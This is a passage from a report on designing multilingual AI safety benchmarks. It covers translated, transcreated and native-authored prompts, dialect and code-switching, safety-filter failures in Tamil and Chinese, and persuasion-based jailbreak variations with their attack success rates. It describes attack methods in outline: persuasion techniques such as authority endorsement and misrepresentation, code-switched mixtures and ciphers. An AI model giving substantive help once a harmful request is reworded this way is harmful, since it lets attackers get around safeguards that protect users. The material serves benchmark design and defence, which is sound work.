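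Translating about 23,000 items is projected to cost $97, or less than half a cent each, excluding repairs and the search for a good configuration. XSafety's human proofreading cost about 12 cents per prompt. A benchmark builder who spends all the savings on adding more languages will have many prompts that no speaker of the language has read.

Even a perfect translation covers only the harms in its source. Wang and colleagues left culture-specific items out of XSafety so that it would suit any language. This is reasonable for comparing languages, but it means that a low ASR on XSafety in Hindi is no evidence that a model handles harms specific to India safely.

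### Transcreation

Transcreation tries to keep the request while making it sound as if it came from the target culture. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, describe a partly automated way to do this. Their benchmark has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, among them Czech, Thai, Hungarian, Malay and Bengali, and combines translated, transcreated and native text. The transcreated entries start as English safety data and go through the following steps:

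1. **Translate.** Google Translate or a language model writes a first version.
2. **Estimate.** The system grades that version against the needs of a safety test, including local references, cultural sensitivities and whether the harmful intent survives.
3. **Refine.** A language model rewrites any version that scores below a threshold.
4. **Review.** Human annotators read the results and correct them further.

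The estimate step sets this apart from ordinary machine translation. A check written for safety data should catch a fluent translation that has lost the original's threat, which a general quality check would accept.

The team inspected 500 randomly sampled Bengali and Malay transcreations. Plain translation by a language model produced errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. After the full procedure, the rates were 12% and 3%. These figures compare only the raw translations with the final prompts, so they don't show how much each step contributed or whether professional translators working alone would have done better.

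Ning and colleagues class both Bengali and Malay as low-resource languages, yet the raw Bengali translations had twice as many errors as the Malay ones. Anyone who tested a model on the raw translations would partly have measured translation quality.

The remaining errors can distort results. If every flawed prompt led to a harmless reply because the model could not understand it, a true ASR of 20% would appear as 17.6% in Bengali and 19.4% in Malay. The model would seem nearly 2 points safer in Bengali even though it was equally safe in both languages. Builders should therefore publish each language's error rate beside its ASR.

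Human transcreation costs much more than proofreading. Mustafa and Wu report that professionals earned $19 to $54 an hour working on RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages. If we assume they complete ten prompts an hour, each prompt would cost roughly $2 to $5.

A simpler kind of adaptation only swaps names. CultureGuard contains 386,000 samples in nine languages. According to Mustafa and Wu, it used a language model to adapt English data and then machine-translated the output. The adaptation replaced institutional references, such as a US Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, but kept the Western harm categories.

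This swap is worth making because an Indian user would not ask about Social Security numbers, but it can only produce an Indian version of an American request. If a kind of fraud occurs in India but not in the United States, there is no source prompt to adapt. *LinguaSafe*'s transcreated entries have the same limit because they also begin in English. The extra steps in transcreation improve the language but do not widen the range of harms, and Mustafa and Wu describe the benchmark's harm categories as also Western-derived.

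Adaptation can also change prompts so much that results are no longer comparable across languages. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) is a safety benchmark for Kazakh and Russian, adapted from a Chinese one. A Chinese speaker translated the questions into English, and eight native speakers of Kazakh or Russian then translated them into their own languages and localised them. Replacing the names Daisy and John with Aizhan and Nurlan barely changes a request, but replacing a question about a Chinese dynasty with one about Kazakh history changes the knowledge needed to answer it, and a model may have far less knowledge of Kazakh history. Benchmark builders should mark substitutions that change the knowledge needed and leave them out of any direct comparison with the source language.

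### Native authorship

Having native speakers write the prompts avoids translation errors, but it requires recruiting and guiding them. For *AraSafe*, Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) worked with data vendors in Egypt and Syria to recruit 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries. Participants typed prompts into a chatbot, both on subjects they chose and under set headings such as religion, sports and safety. Under the safety heading, they tested how the model handled sensitive or harmful content.

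Reviewers checked a tenth of each participant's prompts and excluded participants whose work was repetitive or off topic. In three months the participants wrote more than 120,000 prompts, and the team took a random sample of about 12,000. Two experts labelled each one as safe or as belonging to one of eight kinds of harm. They agreed on whether a prompt was harmful for 97% of the prompts, and on the exact category for 82%.

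Of the 110 participants, 74 were from Egypt and 23 from Syria, while Algeria, Tunisia, Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Palestine had one each. One Saudi participant can't represent how people in Saudi Arabia write, so the set is closer to an Egyptian and Syrian benchmark than to a pan-Arab one. The skew matches the vendors' locations and reflects who was easy to recruit. A builder can limit it by setting a quota for each country before recruitment starts.

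Harmful prompts were also scarce, making up only about 10% of the sample, including 29 prompts for explicit content and 22 for misinformation. At that rate, a builder would have to collect and label about 2,900 prompts to get 300 harmful ones, and some categories would still be too small to report separately. To compensate, the team added about 12,000 harmful Arabic prompts, intended mainly for training classifiers, but these were written by GPT-4o rather than by native speakers.

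*AraSafe*'s published results also measure something different from an ASR, because the paper asked models to label prompts as safe or harmful and did not score the models' responses. A model can recognise a harmful request and still help with it, so these results are evidence about recognition only.

Native-authored sets can be small when people write and check every item. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents 801 human-curated Arabic prompts across eight harm categories and eight ways of phrasing an attack. That averages 12 or 13 prompts per combination, enough to find a serious weakness but too few to compare combinations reliably.

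Published costs are rare. *Flames* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,251 Chinese prompts written by crowd workers, reports an average cost of about 10 yuan per prompt, or roughly $1.40 at the time. This is more than ten times XSafety's proofreading cost, and Chinese has an unusually large pool of workers. For smaller languages, the main expense may be organisation. Mustafa and Wu report that AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

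In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to get local content at lower cost by having language models write the prompts and native speakers choose among them. The benchmark covers ten countries, with one language for each. Each of its five broad harm categories contains five subcategories shared by every country and five specific to one country.

A language model with web search proposed ten country-specific subcategories for each category, a second model screened them, and two native speakers picked the best five. For every subcategory, a model then wrote 16 requests in the local language. Automatic scoring cut these to four, and the same kind of review by two native speakers cut them to three. This produced 150 basic requests per country, from which the team made 450 adversarial prompts. All 20 reviewers had lived in their country for at least 15 years, and half were co-authors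 of the paper.

This process needs only two speakers per country, and it produces prompts about local platforms and laws. But reviewers could only choose from the harms the models generated, and a web search will probably miss abuse that spreads by word of mouth and leaves little trace online. A builder could ask reviewers to add their own harms before they see the candidates. A model also worded the prompts to imitate a Korean or Turkish speaker, so they aren't strictly native-authored, even though their subjects are local.

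### Harms without an English counterpart

Some local harms are variants of familiar offences. In South Korea's *jeonse* rental system, tenants pay landlords a large lump-sum deposit, and criminals exploit the system to steal these deposits. The offence fits the English category of fraud, but as Choi and colleagues point out, translating general English prompts would not produce a prompt about it.

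Others have no matching category, because the harm depends on local history, law or belief. *Qorǵau* has separate categories for controversial historical events and regional or racial issues in Kazakhstan. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, has one for misrepresenting Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy.

Local categories make it harder to define a correct answer. Theft of a deposit is wrong everywhere, but many countries also restrict criticism of a ruler or a religion. If a benchmark rewards refusing every question about a banned political subject, a model can get a good safety score by helping to enforce censorship. Builders have to decide whether to test against local law, local opinion or a wider standard such as human rights, and state their choice in the scoring rule.

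*XL-SafetyBench* partly avoids this difficulty with a separate set of 1,000 everyday requests that contain a local sensitivity as a minor detail, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums, which signify death in France, as a thank-you present. A model passes if it points out the problem, and it doesn't have to refuse. Ten leading models recognised the sensitivity 83.2% of the time when a short request centred on it, but only 49.9% when it was incidental to a larger task, so a model that can recognise a custom evidently won't always mention it when it matters.

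Local subjects do seem to produce more unsafe answers. *Qorǵau* adds 1,062 Kazakhstan-specific and 597 Russia-specific questions, written by six native speakers, to 2,724 localised general questions in each language. Dividing the published counts of unsafe answers by the number of questions gives these rates:

| Model and language | General questions | Region-specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Russian | 2.9% | 28.0% |
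| Claude, Russian | 0.7% | 16.0% |
| YandexGPT, Russian | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o, Kazakh | 1.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude, Kazakh | 1.4% | 9.0% |

The exception was YandexGPT, from the Russian company Yandex, which did worse than the others on general questions in Russian but much better on regional ones. A test with only general questions would not have shown this reversal. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that YandexGPT is better aligned with regional norms, but also note that it often deflects risky questions with stock phrases such as "I don't know".

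However, the two columns are not fully comparable, because the team wrote separate safety criteria for each risk area, with special criteria for Kazakhstan and Russia. Stricter rules could account for some of the gap. The models also date from 2024 or early 2025. An Arabic benchmark built from the same Chinese source shows how much a local scoring rule can affect results. It combines about 2,700 translated and localised questions with 3,100 region-specific ones from 22 native speakers, and its paper reported that models were much less safe in Arabic than in English. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, reviewed a sample of answers by hand and concluded that a high rate of false positives had affected this finding, so it changed one of the scoring questions.

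*Flames* is a locally framed benchmark that gives a strikingly different score. It tests fairness, safety, legality, data protection and morality, and its morality prompts draw on Chinese values such as harmony, benevolence and courtesy. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 53.09% of the open-ended prompts in *Flames*, compared with 3.1% on CValues, another Chinese benchmark, and 1.63% on Safety-Prompts, the Chinese set that supplied most of XSafety's requests. Mustafa and Wu take this as a sign that models that do well on translated prompts may fail when a scenario requires knowledge of local values.

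The comparison is weak evidence for that claim, because all three sets are in Chinese and *Flames* differs from the others in several ways at once:

- **Selection:** its makers kept a prompt only if it had already produced a bad answer from at least one model, which guarantees a high failure rate.
- **Wording:** its writers used techniques for disguising harmful intent, while the other two sets are simpler.
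- **Scoring:** for most topics, an answer counted as fully harmless only if it also pointed out the harm in the prompt.
- **Subject:** only 522 of the 2,251 prompts, or 23%, belong to the morality category, where the Chinese values appear.

Local framing may have contributed to the 53%, but these numbers can't isolate its effect. To test it fairly, researchers would write each request with and without the local setting, keep every prompt regardless of how the models responded, and score both versions by the same rule.

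### How existing benchmarks measure up

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, of which 27 test safety and 10 test general ability. They scored each from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions, where 0 means that a feature is absent or minimal and 2 that it is systematic. The averages for the 27 safety benchmarks were as follows:

| Dimension | What earns a 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
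| Separate results by language | Full breakdown with analysis | 1.44 |
| Acknowledging scarce data | A method for dealing with it | 1.33 |
| Native data | Mostly native in origin | 1.07 |
| Cultural adaptation | Local design from the outset | 0.96 |
| Over-refusal | Direct measurement on harmless prompts | 0.93 |
| Local harm categories | Categories derived locally | 0.81 |
| Community validation | Participation throughout the design | 0.78 |
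| Practical use | Use in a live service | 0.78 |
| Dialect and code-switching | A core, varied test condition | 0.44 |

Benchmarks score best on reporting, which takes little work once the data exist, and worse on the features that require local people. The average score is lowest for dialect and code-switching (mixing languages within a message), where 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks scored zero.

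Total scores are less useful. *AraSafe* and MultiJail both received 8 out of 18, but *AraSafe* scored 4 out of 6 for cultural grounding and 0 for transparency and practical use, while MultiJail scored 1 and 4 on the same two criteria. Mustafa and Wu therefore present the scores as profiles and advise against using them to rank benchmarks.

The scores also depend on who assigned them. One author scored all 37 benchmarks, and the other independently rescored 12. They gave the same score in 51% of cases and were within one point in 92%. Their weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.43, which is moderate. Agreement was good on local harm categories (0.71) but poor on native data and on dialect (both 0.21). The two then settled their disagreements and tightened the vaguest definitions, but no second person scored the full set. On a three-point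 scale, one point is often the difference between partial and full credit, so a builder should read the original description of a benchmark before relying on its score for native data.

The rubric also assumes that native data and local categories make a benchmark better. Mustafa and Wu say that native-authored benchmarks consistently find weaknesses that translated ones miss, but they cite only *LinguaSafe* and IndoSafety for this. They acknowledge that nobody has shown how much the safety of deployed systems improves with better benchmark design.

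### Holding both kinds of prompt

It is hard to make test prompts both authentic and comparable across languages, because comparable prompts need equivalents in other languages and the most authentic prompts often have none. In *LinguaSafe*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability score (lower is safer) was 5.93 in Thai and 28.27 in Hungarian, although the benchmark puts both languages at the same resource level. Because each language has its own native material, readers can't tell from the overall scores whether the model was weaker in Hungarian or the Hungarian content was harder.

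*XL-SafetyBench* has the same problem. Its average ASR was 34.5% for the United States and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates, but Choi and colleagues used only one language per country, so they cannot separate the effect of Arabic from that of the Emirati subject matter. Even within shared subcategories, the requests are only loosely parallel, because a model wrote new ones for each country.

A benchmark can keep both properties if it uses two sets of prompts and reports them separately. The parallel core contains the same requests translated into every language and checked by speakers. The local set contains requests that native speakers write about harms in their own country. The builder then translates the local set into English without adapting it, so that only the language changes. Goloburda and colleagues did something similar when they translated the Kazakhstan-specific questions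 into Russian without localising them.

For Kazakh, a builder could read the results like this:

- **The core has a higher ASR in Kazakh than in English:** the model's refusals carry over poorly into Kazakh, even for familiar harms.
- **The local set has a high ASR in both Kazakh and English:** the model handles the subject badly, whatever the language.
- **The local set has a high ASR only in Kazakh:** the model can recognise the harm in English but fails to do so in the language in which people will ask about it.

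The translator should leave local terms unexplained in the English version. A note that *jeonse* is a housing deposit, for instance, could help the model recognise a fraud it would otherwise miss. *XL-SafetyBench* includes a check of this type for its cultural requests. Switching the prompts to English led models to notice more sensitivities for countries with non-European languages and fewer for countries with European languages.

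The local set does not have to be large. At the 2023 rates from XSafety and *Flames*, proofreading 300 core prompts would cost about $36 and writing 150 local ones about $210, excluding translation, model runs and scoring. Prices for Kazakh could be several times higher and still be modest for an organisation planning to deploy a chatbot nationally. Mustafa and Wu recommend that every multilingual benchmark contain a minimum amount of native-authored data, but they don't specify how much. They also recommend stating what share of the prompts came from each method, which is easier to do. If every prompt is labelled with its origin and any seed request, anyone can recalculate the results for either set.

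A single average over both sets would bring back the original problem, since it would change with the proportion of local prompts. Only the core should be used to rank languages. If there is money for only one set, a developer checking whether a model's refusals hold across 20 languages should build the core, and a health ministry deciding whether to offer a chatbot in Kazakhstan should start with the local prompts.

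## Including dialect, mixed languages and informal writing

A benchmark written only in the standard variety of a language may misrepresent how its speakers write. Even a native speaker can write a prompt in flawless Arabic or Indonesian that hardly anyone would type into a chatbot. People learn the standard written variety at school and read it in newspapers, but they often write to friends quite differently. Arabic speakers, for example, grow up with a regional dialect whose vocabulary and grammar differ from those of Modern Standard Arabic.

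Everyday writing departs from the standard in four main ways:

| Term | Meaning | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | The form of a language particular to a region or social group | "What do you want?" is *madha turid* in Modern Standard Arabic and *ayez eh* in Egyptian Arabic |
| Register | The level of formality | "I don't know" is *saya tidak tahu* in formal Indonesian and *gue nggak tau* among friends in Jakarta |
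| Code-switching | Mixing languages within one message or sentence | *Kal meeting hai, please time pe aana* (Hindi and English for "There's a meeting tomorrow, please come on time") |
| Romanised writing | Latin letters for a language that normally has another script | *aap kaise hain* for the Hindi आप कैसे हैं ("How are you?") |

Dialect, mixed languages and informal writing often occur together. The Hindi-English message, for example, is also romanised. Some mixtures have become distinct varieties. Singlish, an English-based creole widely spoken in Singapore, has absorbed words from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. To *chope* a seat, for instance, is to reserve it by leaving something on it.

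Informal wording could raise a model's attack success rate (ASR) if the model fails to recognise a harmful request in slang, or lower it if the model misunderstands the slang and gives a useless answer. Few benchmarks measure the effect. Mustafa and Wu gave full marks for dialect and code-switching to only three of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed. Two of those come from Singapore, and the review found no equivalent for South Asia or West Africa.

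### Formal and colloquial Indonesian

Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, tested register directly. They sampled 500 prompts from a larger set in formal Indonesian and prepared each one in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau as well. The last three are separate languages of Indonesia, not dialects of Indonesian. Google Translate drafted the versions in these languages, GPT-4o drafted the colloquial ones, and native speakers edited them all. The team tested ten models, leaving out regional languages that a model did not support, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the models:

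| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| SEA-LION | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | not tested |
| SahabatAI | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | not tested |
| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | not tested |

Colloquial wording made only a small difference. The rate rose for eight of the ten models, stayed the same for one and fell for one, and the average went from 13.9% to 15.1%. Seven of the eight rises were 3.2 percentage points or less (at most 16 of 500 prompts). The largest was 6.2 points, for SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesian. Mustafa and Wu describe models as much less safe in colloquial Indonesian, but these figures support that mainly for the regional languages, and only for some models.

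Two language varieties can produce similar numbers of unsafe answers but on different prompts. Azmi and colleagues compared pairs of varieties on SahabatAI and found that, of the prompts that produced an unsafe answer in at least one variety, an average of only 34% did so in both. Some of this mismatch may be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The overlap was highest between formal and colloquial Indonesian, but a developer who tested only formal prompts could still miss some requests that produce unsafe answers when worded casually.

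The colloquial prompts may also understate the effect of register. They are casual versions of complete, carefully written requests, so they probably have fewer abbreviations, missing words and typing errors than real chat messages.

Azmi and colleagues then fine-tuned Sailor2, the least safe of the ten models, on about 2,000 safe answers in formal Indonesian. Its unsafe answers fell from 164 to 29 out of 500 in colloquial Indonesian and from 196 to 45 in Javanese. A developer may therefore not need training data in every variety, but still needs to test each one to see whether the improvement carried over.

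### Singlish and the choice of task

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SGToxicGuard, which covers English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It takes hateful statements from an earlier test of hate-speech detection, between 1,581 and 2,563 per language. In one task the model replies to a statement in conversation, and in another it is asked to turn the statement into a social media post. GPT-4o mini judged the results for six models, including itself.

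In conversation, GPT-4o mini gave hateful replies to none of the English statements and 0.09% of the Singlish ones. When asked to write posts, it produced hateful ones 1.52% of the time in English, 32.20% in Singlish and 44.95% in Tamil. All six models wrote more hateful posts in Singlish than in English, with Qwen2.5-7B's rate rising from 0.12% in English to 36.34% in Singlish. On the conversation task alone, GPT-4o mini would have seemed almost equally safe in English and Singlish, so a test of dialect should include writing tasks as well as conversation.

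The sets are not fully parallel, since English has 249 more statements than Singlish, and the judge may understand Singlish less well than English. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points, but they make differences of a few points hard to interpret.

A smaller third task shows how scoring can distort a comparison between language varieties. The model had to complete a hateful sentence by choosing a social group or a neutral option such as "I am not sure". Hu and colleagues counted invalid answers as neutral, and 97% of GPT-4o mini's answers in English were invalid. Its low rate of biased answers in English could therefore reflect refusals or a failure to follow the format, so benchmark builders should report invalid answers separately.

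### Safety filters in Singapore

A chatbot's safety also depends on the filters that screen its messages. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 such filters on RabakBench, which contains 1,341 texts in each of Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The Singlish texts came from local web forums, from templates that turned forum comments into requests, and from language models instructed to find texts that filters misjudge. Three language models labelled each text by majority vote. The team chose these models because their labels agreed well with those of six fluent Singlish speakers on 50 examples. GPT-4o mini then translated the texts into the other three languages, and each translation kept the label of the Singlish original.

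The filters' scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either measure is low. A filter with 90% precision and 10% recall gets 18%, although the average of the two is 50%. These are the F1 scores, in percent, of four of the filters:

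| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.89 | 68.82 | 39.04 | 2.32 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.50 | 0.59 | 18.49 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.00 | 68.20 | 63.18 | 6.86 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.37 | 67.95 | 74.30 | 73.56 |

Mustafa and Wu give the Amazon (AWS) filter's Chinese score as 0.06%, but the results table in Chua and colleagues has 0.59%.

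By either number, the filter catches almost no harmful text in Chinese. About 1,027 of the 1,341 texts in each language are harmful. With its F1 of 2.32% in Tamil, WildGuard could have caught only about 12 to 16 of them, whatever its precision. By the same calculation, Amazon's filter caught three or four in Chinese.

Limited language support explains these failures. Mustafa and Wu classify WildGuard as English-only, and Amazon's documentation lists support for English, French and Spanish. But a company in Singapore that tested either filter only in English or Singlish could easily conclude that it worked. After launch, its logs would show almost no harmful messages in Tamil, whether or not Tamil speakers wrote any. The company should therefore test a filter on known harmful texts in each language its customers use, and find another filter for any language in which it fails.

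Poor translation does not explain the collapse, because the texts were clear enough for filters that can process Tamil. Language experts rated the Tamil translations at only 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for Chinese and 4.09 for Malay. Yet Google's filter scored 73.56% on the same Tamil texts, and Alibaba's newer Qwen3Guard scored 83.26%.

The higher scores are less impressive than they look because 76.6% of the texts are harmful. A filter that flagged every message would have an F1 of about 87%, higher than WildGuard's on Singlish. The comparison on Singlish is also uneven because the builders searched for texts that fooled five particular filters, including Amazon's and OpenAI's but not WildGuard or Google's.

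F1 also changes with the share of harmful messages, so benchmark F1 scores do not apply to live traffic. A filter that flags 80% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones would have an F1 of about 87% on RabakBench. If only 1% of real messages were harmful, its F1 would fall to about 14%, and more than nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms. Someone choosing a filter should ask for recall and the false-alarm rate in each language, since neither depends directly on how common harmful messages are.

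### Mixtures that nobody speaks

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) tests a much more extreme kind of mixing. Its CSRT set has 315 requests based on MultiJail, which were rewritten by GPT-4o to combine words from about eight languages each, on average. Across the six models in the main comparison, the average attack success rate was about 14% in English and 30% for the mixed versions. The paper's headline figure of a 46.7% increase does not follow from these rates. Claude 3 Sonnet stayed at 3.18%, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 reached 46.74%.

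No community writes sentences that mix Italian, Korean, Swahili and Javanese, so such a sentence tests how robust safeguards are to strange input. It doesn't show how they respond to a bilingual person who writes normally.

Yoo and colleagues reply that code-switching is common and that mixtures of just two languages also raised the ASR, though by less. This partly answers the objection, but the experiment used every possible pair of its ten languages. Only 9 of the 45 pairs include English, and many of the others, such as Italian with Javanese, are rare in daily life. The paper also treats naturalness as a minor concern because code-switched text is inherently incomplete. But bilingual speakers have habits about which words they switch and where, and a machine-made mixture can fail to follow them.

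The objection therefore holds for the main CSRT results, which are useful to a developer worried about attackers but weak evidence about ordinary users. A benchmark can include both the mixtures attackers might use and those ordinary users write, as long as it reports the results separately. A Hindi-English set meant to represent ordinary use should contain the mixtures that Hindi speakers actually write.

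### Choosing, writing and checking the varieties

A builder should start with the standard variety and the most common everyday one, which they can identify from chat logs or by asking local speakers. For a service in Cairo, these would be Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic. The builder can add other dialects and mixtures later if users write in them.

Each added variety needs enough prompts to detect a realistic difference. The earlier example of 300 requests in both English and Bengali had a margin of error of about 3.2 points. A set of that size could miss most of the increases in *IndoSafety*, but it would clearly detect a jump as large as GPT-4o mini's in Singlish.

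The writers should be people who use the variety every day, and their instructions should tell them not to correct it. RabakBench shows why this matters. For each language, professionals chose 20 example translations of Singlish from machine translations and versions they had written themselves. They kept nine machine translations in Chinese and nine in Tamil, but only two in Malay, where they replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones to keep the tone of the Singlish.

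To check that machine-drafted prompts sound natural, a builder can mix them with human-written ones and ask other speakers to rate them all without knowing which is which. The human-written prompts provide a necessary baseline. In RabakBench, even the translations that professionals had approved scored only 3.30 in Tamil, so the machine translations' 2.49 partly reflects strict raters or the difficulty of putting Singlish into Tamil. Only two people rated the Tamil and Malay texts, compared with five for the Chinese, so each person's taste had a lot of weight.

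Keeping the meaning constant is harder, because a casual rewrite can make a request vaguer or less serious. Before rewriting, the builder can list what must stay the same, such as the aim, the target and the amount of detail requested. A second speaker who has not seen the original then restates the new version in the standard variety, and the builder compares this restatement with the original.

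Software is a poor substitute for that second speaker. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate its own translations back into Singlish and measured how similar the results were to the originals. Tamil scored highest of the three languages, although human experts rated its translations lowest. A model can apparently recover the original meaning from a translation that people find poor.

Romanised writing allows the cleanest comparison because the script can change while the words stay the same. None of these four benchmarks reports romanised text as a separate condition. Automatic conversion spells each word consistently, but real users don't (*kaise* may also appear as *kese*), so speakers should retype the prompts as they would on their own phones. A builder who also wants to test slang or English words should add them in a separate version, or they won't be able to tell which change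 affected the score.

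## Writing persuasive versions of a request

A builder can treat persuasion as a test variable by keeping the aim of a seed request and adding a reason, an authority, a claimed purpose or an assumption that the model already agrees. If nothing else differs between the plain and persuasive versions, the gap between their attack success rates (ASRs) is the effect of the persuasion:

effect of persuasion = ASR of persuasive versions − ASR of plain requests

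The persuasive version of a request usually differs from the plain version in more than persuasion. Adding an argument makes the message longer and often more polite, and it can change what the message asks for. Length is the easiest of these differences to control. Benchmark builders can pad some plain requests with irrelevant details until they are as long as the persuasive versions, then check whether the padding alone changes the model's answers.

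### The main techniques

Results by technique mean little unless the builder defines each technique. Six common ones are:

- **Logical appeal:** gives a reason why it would be sensible to answer.
- **Authority endorsement:** cites an institution or other trusted source in support of the request.
- **Misrepresentation:** gives a false account of who is asking or why.
- **Anchoring:** opens with a figure, example or demand against which the reader will judge the request.
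- **Priming:** uses earlier words or cues to influence how the reader takes the request.
- **Confirmation bias:** presents the request as following from something the reader supposedly believes already.

Much of this vocabulary comes from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng et al., 2024), which lists forty techniques under thirteen strategies. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) reduces that list to six groups: logic and evidence, authority, emotion and obligation, repetition, urgency, and coercion.

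A reviewer can easily see whether a message cites an authority. Anchoring, priming and confirmation bias are harder to label because they are psychological effects observed in people, and two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an opening sentence primes the reader. The builder should therefore define these three by visible features of the text, such as a number placed before the request.

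Misrepresentation is hard to identify from the wording alone because an honest user could send the same message. Techniques can also overlap, as when a message cites an official and gives the official's reasons, so it helps to record one main technique for each prompt and list any others.

### The design of SORRY-Bench

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, made wording a test condition. Their benchmark has 440 base requests, ten in each of 44 categories, all phrased as commands so that the style is constant. Each request also appears in 20 variations, which adds 8,800 prompts:

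| Family | Number | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 6 | Question, slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, role play, misspellings |
| Persuasion | 5 | Logical appeal, authority endorsement, misrepresentation, evidence-based persuasion, expert endorsement |
| Cipher | 4 | Encoded text, such as Morse code |
| Language | 5 | Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Chinese, French |

GPT-4 wrote the style and persuasion variations, and Google Translate produced the translations. An LLM judge decided whether each answer gave substantial help with the original request, whatever wording the model had received. Xie and colleagues call the share of answers that did the fulfilment rate, which is the same measure as the attack success rate (ASR).

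Nearly half of the base requests (200 of 440) concern topics on which developers' policies differ, or advice that a model may not be qualified to give. The rate can therefore count responses that many developers would allow, such as helping with a request to draft a lease.

Each variation changes only one thing, so the persuasive versions are all in English and the translations all use plain wording. This isolates the effect of each change but cannot show how the two combine. Deng and colleagues tested a combination with their jailbreak text, and IndicSafeEval tests one with persuasive requests in four Indian languages.

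The original results are now dated, but they show why persuasion attracted attention. The team ran all 20 variations on eight models. Across the eight models and five persuasion techniques, persuasion raised the fulfilment rate in 39 of 40 comparisons. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the base requests and about 90% of the persuasive versions. Translation changed its rate by at most 4 percentage points, so GPT-4o would have seemed consistent in a test that varied only the language.

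### A 2026 audit of newer models

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, applied all 20 variations to 17 model configurations. These were nine models, three of them commercial, and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The table gives fulfilment rates, in percent, for the eight configurations with published results by family, leaving out a model that the team retrained itself:

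| Model | Base requests | Writing style | Persuasion | Cipher | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 82.8 | 1.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 34.2 | 88.4 | 2.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 | 41.3 |
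| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 58.6 | 61.9 | 97.1 | 0.9 | 32.6 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 83.0 | 87.7 | 97.1 | 6.9 | 25.9 |

Persuasion had the highest rate of the four families for every model except GPT-5.5. It more than doubled the rates of both Claude models, whose highest rate for a single technique was about 58%, for logical appeal. The small Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest rate in the table on base requests but 82.8% on persuasive ones, so its base rate is a poor guide to how it handles persuasion.

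GPT-5.5 is the encouraging exception, although part of its result may come from outside the model. When Latif and colleagues tested it on the 440 base requests, 54 answers were empty and OpenAI's systems blocked another 37 requests. The audit counted all 91 as safe. Blocking a request also protects users, but an empty answer may be a technical fault.

An average over all 20 variations would hide the effect of persuasion. Claude Opus 4.8's rate doubles under persuasion, but its low rates on ciphers and translations bring the average down to 21.0%, below its 23.2% on base requests. Judging by the average alone, rewording would seem to make the model slightly safer.

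Those low rates are poor evidence of safety. A model may give no harmful help simply because it cannot decode the request. The software also decoded every reply to a cipher prompt, which turned replies in ordinary English into nonsense that the judge scored as harmless.

The commercial models do even better in the translation column, where their rates are about half their English rates or lower. This conflicts with most of the evidence on language gaps, and the method may explain it. Latif and colleagues used a small open model to translate the replies back into English, and translated only the first 3,000 characters of each. Harmful content that came after that point, or was garbled in translation, would not have counted.

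The scores also depend on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge marked 23.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers to the base requests as unsafe, while a different LLM judge marked 5.5%. In tests against human labels, SORRY-Bench's judge wrongly marked about 9% of the unhelpful answers as fulfilment, so a model that fulfilled nothing could still score about 9%. The table is therefore most reliable for comparing the persuasion rate with the base rate in the same row. A constant 9% error can't explain such large rises, though the judge may make more mistakes on answers to persuasive versions.

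Very high rates also limit what a benchmark can measure. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3's rate on base requests by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model's size. With the most effective variation, every size was above 92% with reasoning on or off, which left little room for a difference. A benchmark that keeps only the most effective technique could likewise fail to show differences between languages.

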